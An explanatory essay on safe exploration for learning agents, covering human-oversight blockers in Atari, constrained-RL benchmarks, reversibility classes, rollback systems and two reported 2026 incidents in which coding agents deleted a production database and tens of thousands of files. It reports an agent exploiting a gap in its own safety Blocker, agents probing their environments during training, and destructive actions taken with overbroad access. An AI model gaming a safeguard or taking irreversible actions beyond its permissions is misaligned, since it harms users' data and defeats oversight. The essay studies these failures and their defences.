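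Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An agent that received large penalties but no blocking kept causing catastrophes in every game.

The researchers used Pong to find out why agents kept attempting catastrophes. An agent that had mastered the game under the Blocker still attempted a catastrophe about 12 times per 1,000 episodes. When they switched off learning, the rate fell to 3, and when they also made the agent always take its most probable action, it fell to 0. Making the agent always take its most probable action while it was still learning did not lower the rate. This suggests that the agent attempted catastrophes mainly because it forgot to avoid them as it kept learning.

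Road Runner exposed a different weakness. By following the reward, the agent in effect searched for gaps in its own safeguard, the Blocker. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the easy first level and score more points there. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It went along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger in that unusual position. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

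Labour is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human's time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

Training the Blocker in Pong takes about 4.4 hours of human watching (0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes). There are few frames per catastrophe because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes all the time. Once the agent has learned to avoid them, the number rises to about 100,000, and training the same Blocker would take 110 days of watching. A more careful agent therefore makes the human's job longer, because the Blocker has fewer catastrophes to learn from. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the estimate is at least a year. The experiments included only catastrophes that a last-moment correction can prevent, which leaves out cases where the fatal error came hundreds of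 frames earlier.

### Limiting the worst episodes

The Safety Gym experiments described so far limited the average cost. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) instead limited the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes. Their algorithm estimates the distribution of future costs and raises the penalty weight while the CVaR of that distribution is above the limit. They reported that it controlled risk better than methods that limit expected cost.

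The algorithm has to estimate the tail before it can limit it. The first version assumed that costs follow a bell curve. For policy B, which has a cost of 1,000 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest, a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts the average of the worst 1% at about 275, rather than the actual 1,000. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022) acknowledges that the bell curve may underestimate cost, and offers a more cautious method that estimates the percentiles directly. But this method also has to learn from experience. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that if the estimate of tail risk is too low early in training, the penalty stays too weak to prevent violations. That paper instead adjusts the penalty using the costs of completed episodes, so bad episodes have to happen before the penalty can respond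 to them.

### Starting from a cautious policy

The most convincing recent results come from agents that start with a policy that is safe but does not perform very well. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) take a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data and let the agent depart from it only when the cost budget allows. Their algorithm, SOOPER, learns several neural-network models of the environment and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy acts instead. For example, ignoring discounting, if the budget is 25 and the agent has used 10, it may take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 12, but not one with 16.

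The agent practises inside its learned model. Each practice run ends where the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a reward equal to a low estimate of what that policy would earn from there. The agent therefore does best by finding routes that are better than the cautious policy's and still fit the budget. An extra reward for visiting uncertain states helps the models improve, which makes the estimates less pessimistic and allows the agent to do more.

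Wendl and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks, including some from Safety Gym, after training the cautious policies under slightly wrong physics. The highest cost they recorded during learning was within the limit on all five. The method also stayed within the limit on a balancing task that the agent saw only through camera images, and on one of Point's goal tasks with a cautious policy learned from 2 million recorded steps. They also ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car's reward roughly doubled and its cost stayed within the limit throughout.

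This is much closer to safe exploration than 250,000 unsafe steps, but the limit applies to expected cost, so single episodes may exceed it. The proof that SOOPER meets the limit in every episode, with high probability, assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the models' uncertainty estimates are accurate. Someone also has to collect those 2 million steps, which is safe in a simulator but in the real world carries the risks that the agent later avoids.

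### Where scores stand now

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger successor to Safety Gym. Its best scores are hard to rank because researchers set different limits on safety violations. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) set the limit to zero, on the grounds that no catastrophic failure is acceptable, and compared a new method with ten others. On the harder version of Point's goal task, the new method completed 68% of episodes without a violation. CPO managed 86%, but its reward was negative, so it was failing at the task. Another method earned three times the new method's reward but completed only 15% of episodes without a violation. On easier tasks, such as keeping to a speed limit, the new method was safe in 98% to 100% of episodes.

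The new method's average cost on the goal task was 18. It would have passed by the old standard of 25, even though nearly a third of its episodes contained a violation.

Agents that learn a model of the environment can have lower costs. On an easier goal task for Car, the agent in *PIGDreamer*, which has access to extra information during training, had an average cost of 4.2, against 23 to 28 for four model-free methods. But those methods had a limit of 25, while PIGDreamer had a limit of 2, which it exceeded. It also earned less reward than three of the four. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that SafeDreamer, another model-based method, has very few violations but gives up much of the reward, and that it failed to learn a goal task for Doggo, a four-legged robot. Model-free methods did learn that task, so constrained learning can now work on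 Doggo.

These scores describe trained policies. Wagner and colleagues state that "safe exploration is beyond our scope" and assume that training happens somewhere harmless. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), among the newest work on these tasks, trains its agent on recorded data, without exploration. The paper counts a policy as safe on Safety-Gymnasium if its average cost is at most 10 per episode.

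The best result for violations during training is zero. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested a filter, which works much like a shield, on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. When the filter checked actions by simulating their consequences, the agent had no violations and earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered agents. A learned, approximate filter reduced violations but did not eliminate them. As with shields, the result depends on how well the filter can predict the danger.

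### Dangers that somebody put there

These experiments include only dangers that their designers thought of. Random layouts test whether an agent can cope with new arrangements of hazards and vases, but not whether it would notice a kind of harm that nobody had listed. For example, Safety Gym's easier goal environments include one vase, but hitting it does not count as a safety violation, so an agent could hit it in every episode and still have a perfect safety record.

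The dangers are also mild. A hazard in Safety Gym is a circle on the floor that a robot can drive into and out of at a cost of 1 per step, and the simulator resets everything after 1,000 steps, so entering a hazard is neither catastrophic nor irreversible. The same is true of the Atari deaths, and Saunders and colleagues say that researchers don't care if their agents die millions of times. Good results on these tasks show that a method can keep the number of mistakes low, but not that it could avoid every mistake when the first one is final. That is especially hard to establish for agents around people, whose reactions Saunders and colleagues consider too hard to simulate accurately.

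## What reports about agents on real systems show

The agents in those experiments began with little or no knowledge and met only the dangers that somebody had programmed. An agent built on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text, has already read about many dangers, so it can know that deleting a company's main database is a bad idea without ever having deleted one. It can also run commands, edit files and call online services, which means it can meet dangers that nobody programmed.

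Nobody can list every harm that an agent on a real system might cause. The agent can lose files, lock people out of accounts, spend money or reveal a secret to the wrong person, and each of these can happen in countless ways. Whether a command is dangerous also depends on facts about the specific system, such as where a folder points or what an access key unlocks. The agent can't learn those facts from general reading, so it has to find them out by looking or by trying things.

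### Three cases that reports merge

Trying things out during training is the original case, and safe exploration plainly covers it.

After release, an agent still tries things out during a task, even if its policy no longer changes. When a command fails, it may run another to see what happens. Safe exploration covers this too, because the harm comes from not knowing what an action will do. Amodei and colleagues describe the problem broadly enough to include an agent that isn't experimenting but wrongly believes an action is harmless.

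An agent that knows it lacks permission and acts anyway has a different fault. Understanding the consequences better would not necessarily stop it, because the problem is its goal or whose instructions it follows. Safe exploration does not cover this problem, but limiting what an agent can access will contain the damage in all three cases.

The same deletion could belong to any of the three, depending on what the agent knew at the time, and reports seldom include good evidence of what it knew.

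### Two deletions in 2026

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production (live) database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the event on X as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By Crane's account, the agent made a single API call to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and nine seconds later the database and all the backups on the same storage volume were gone.

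The deletion and the outage are fairly well established, since a named founder was describing damage to his own company. MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reported that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. The size of the loss is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported the loss of months of customer data, and the AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss. But The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reported that the company eventually got the data back.

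The explanation for the agent's action is only alleged. According to The Verge, the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting the volume, using an access token that allowed more than PocketOS had realised. Crane also wrote that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken. This list does not establish that the agent knowingly exceeded its permission, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation of an action whether or not it describes what caused the action. The Verge advised readers to treat details from the chatbot with skepticism. The agent could also have broken a rule without knowing that the volume held live data.

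The evidence for the September case is weaker because it comes from a Reddit post that no longer exists. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had "allegedly" deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something") and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* repeat TechRadar's coverage, so they don't confirm it.

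According to InternetUA, a developer asked an AI agent to repair some software, telling it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows junctions, folders that point to other locations on the computer, in this case the live files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent mistook the junctions for ordinary folders, followed them, and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete. It also destroyed the history stored in Git, the version-control system, which the developer might have used to recover the rest. The agent then told him to stop and read because it had broken something.

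If this account is accurate, the agent was wrong about where the folders led, and was neither experimenting nor defying anyone. This is the same kind of failure as when the engineers left the patch of ice out of the shield's model. The command affected about 470 live files a second, so a person watching could have prevented most of the damage only by stopping the command before it began.

In both cases, the action that did the damage also removed a way to repair it. According to SC Media UK, the readers on Reddit blamed the developer for keeping no remote backup. They had a point, because with a copy on another machine he would probably have lost only an afternoon. Whether an action is irreversible depends on how people have set up the system as well as on what the agent does.

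### The runs nobody counts

Safety Gym counted every step, safe or unsafe, but nobody does this for agents on real systems. If two agents each cause one publicised disaster in a year, the first in 10,000 runs and the second in 10 million, the news stories look the same, although the first agent is a thousand times as dangerous per run.

The September developer's agent finished ten jobs without trouble, but the public heard about them only because the eleventh went wrong. Small losses and near misses rarely become news, so bad runs are undercounted too. A rise in reports could mean that agents have become more reckless, or only that more people use them. Case reports therefore cannot establish a failure rate, a trend or whether a safeguard lowers the risk, but a single accurate report can prove that a particular failure is possible.

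### Closing off the outside world during training

OpenAI found that its agents had learned during training to probe their environments when tools failed, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In response, it announced that it will give agents no live internet access during training or evaluation.

This combines two of the 2016 routes, simulation and bounded exploration. One advantage over a cost function is that nobody has to list the harms, because an agent has no way to damage a stranger's server it cannot reach, whether or not anyone foresaw the damage.

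Isolation limits the damage probing can do, but it does not by itself remove the reward for probing. If the reward stays, the agent may keep probing on the live internet after release. The boundary also has to be complete. The September developer had asked for a separate test copy too, but that copy had 614 holes. And isolation can't protect anyone from an agent whose job is to send emails or manage a live database.

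### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Several groups working on agents that act on real systems have returned to Moldovan and Abbeel's idea that an agent should remain able to get back to earlier states. They label each action by what it would take to undo it.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026) presents a scheme with four classes for agents whose users change the instructions halfway through a task. The agent finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and that it cannot exactly undo, goes back to just before that action, compensates for it, and continues from there. This takes the agent back far enough to remove the conflict without throwing away good work. In one run, the user replaced an indoor dinner with an outdoor barbecue, and the agent kept eight earlier steps and compensated for one.

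The researchers tested the rule in 1,008 runs on simulated tools, comparing it with other ways of responding to the change. It wasted 0.78 completed steps per run, against 11.41 for undoing everything and starting again. Another language model scored the results about equally, at 3.07 and 3.17 on a five-point scale. This shows that correct labels save work, but the researchers had labelled the simulated tools in advance, so it doesn't show that an agent could label real tools correctly.

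Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio ρ as the share of its tools that either change nothing or have an exact undo. They infer that a run of n steps will average at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. That does not follow, because ρ doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with one irreversible tool out of four might use it at every step or never.

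In November, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed five classes and attached a suggested policy to each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent puts back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
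| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act alone |

An action counts as restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent itself has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Any action the system does not recognise goes into R4. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 real tools this way and placed 115 of the 203 that change something in R4.

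The two schemes classify sent messages differently. Zhai and colleagues call an email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any content that an agent deliberately sends to outsiders in R4, even if the agent can delete the message, because the readers may already know what it said. Each label fits some emails, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not the leak of a medical record. The stricter label is the better default because an agent can use the more lenient one safely only if it correctly judges how the message will affect its readers, and it may get that wrong.

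Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs to see where their system would have paused to ask a person. In some of the runs, attackers had planted instructions for the agent, and in 29 of these the researchers could identify the harmful action. Their system would have asked about all 29, while a simpler rule, to ask before anything that changes data, would have caught 18. The system caught the other 11 because it treats visits to web pages as a possible way for data to leak. Both rules would also have interrupted many harmless runs. Of 770 that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have gone through without a question. The replay can't show whether people would have answered the questions sensibly, and people who are asked many questions may stop reading them.

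The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. The reviewed ratings matched the original labels in 75 cases and were stricter in most of the others.

This kind of gate might not have prevented the September deletion. The request was to clear out a test copy, which sounds restorable, and a person might well have approved it. Waghmare and Sufi classify an action by what it does if it works as requested, and their classifier does not discover hidden effects.

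### Checkpoints and rollback

An agent can undo a change only if someone saved the earlier state and the agent can return to it. This is called rollback, and a label does not provide it.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's working files and its record of the task each time the model makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint and write itself a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and record from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent try again. This lets the agent learn from a mistake while undoing the damage to its files, which is close to the goal of safe exploration.

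In one task, the agent had to repair a software library while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them. An agent without rollback made new broken files, but they differed from the originals, and it failed the task. The agent with rollback returned to the moment before the error, kept its finished repairs, and succeeded with a different setting.

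In Zhuang and colleagues' tests on 82 long engineering tasks, rollback raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. The rate was 51.2% without the notes and 43.9% without file restoration, both lower than with no rollback at all. These figures measure completed tasks, not avoided harm. The agent also had help that real systems rarely give, because the test environment described the first unmet requirement after each failed attempt.

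AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's working directory. It cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service, so it would not have restored PocketOS's database, which the agent deleted through such a call. It would not have helped in September either if the live files were outside that directory. After sending a message, the agent can go back to a state in which it has no record of sending it, but the recipient still has the message.

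Restoring a saved state can also do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent change a text file, let someone else edit it, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the later edits every time. Merging the versions preserved those edits if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's change. If both changes were on the same line, the merging procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it, even though the database then matched its original state. Returning to the old state is therefore not enough to show that a restoration was safe on a system other people are using.

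*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) uses rollback during learning. Its agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each action in each state. After every step, the agent compares the table's estimate with a new one based on what just happened. If the new estimate is at least three times as bad, the agent returns to its previous state. In the first test, for example, if the table's estimate for a step is −1 and the agent falls off a cliff, with a penalty of 100, it returns to the ledge. The agent records the result in its table whether or not it goes back.

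On a small grid with a cliff along one side, this reduced falls from 2.21 to 0.004 per episode. In a simulated taxi, it reduced illegal pick-ups and drop-offs from 110 to 0.07 per episode. The agent also kept an estimate of how reversible each action was, but rollback alone did as well as the full method, and using the estimate alone made both results slightly worse.

In the taxi task, the agent with rollback made almost no illegal moves, but it rolled back about 111 times per episode, nearly the same as the number of illegal moves made without rollback. It apparently kept attempting illegal moves about as often, and the simulator cancelled them. In the cliff task, both agents took about 180 steps to cover a route that needs 13, so neither had learned much on average. The experiment shows that undoing mistakes removes their consequences, but it gives little sign that the agent learned to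 stop making them.

Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a way to restore the previous state, which is easy in a simulated grid but can be hard in a real system, where loading a saved state can't undo an agent's fall off a cliff.

### Whether capability makes the problem easier

One view is that more capable agents have less need for dangerous trials, because they know more to begin with and can check before they act. Of the 536 tools that Waghmare and Sufi labelled, 333 only read or look things up, so an agent can often check where a folder points before it deletes anything. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to agents that rule nothing out, so it may not apply to an agent with strong prior knowledge. A capable agent should also be better at judging when to ask a mentor.

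The opposing view is that the mistakes capable agents still make do more harm, because people give these agents longer tasks and wider access, and the agents work faster than anyone can watch. Capable agents may also be more persistent. When an error message would make a weaker agent give up, they look for another way to finish the job, which means exploring on a live system.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that blocks any change unless it can find a good enough way to undo it. They tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. It improved results in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, four of the weaker models did better with the gate, but Qwen3.5-27B, which had the best score without it, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Zhuang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they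 used a separate model to block actions it classified as unsafe. GPT-5.4 finished far fewer tasks, while its smaller version did about as well as before.

These results are weak evidence for the first view. They fit it, because an agent that seldom makes mistakes gains little from a gate and loses any useful actions the gate forbids. But both experiments measured completed tasks, which Kang and colleagues note is not a direct measure of harm prevented. A gate that stopped one disaster in a thousand runs but spoiled fifty ordinary tasks would look like a failure by this measure.

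The two views are compatible, because expected harm is the number of mistakes multiplied by the average damage of each. If a new agent makes a tenth as many mistakes but each does twenty times the damage, the total doubles. Neither number is available for agents on real systems. The two deletions suggest a limit to the first view, though. If the accounts are right, each agent lacked a fact about the system it was working on, such as what a volume held or where a folder led. General knowledge could not have supplied that fact, so a more capable agent would have avoided the damage only if it had thought to check.
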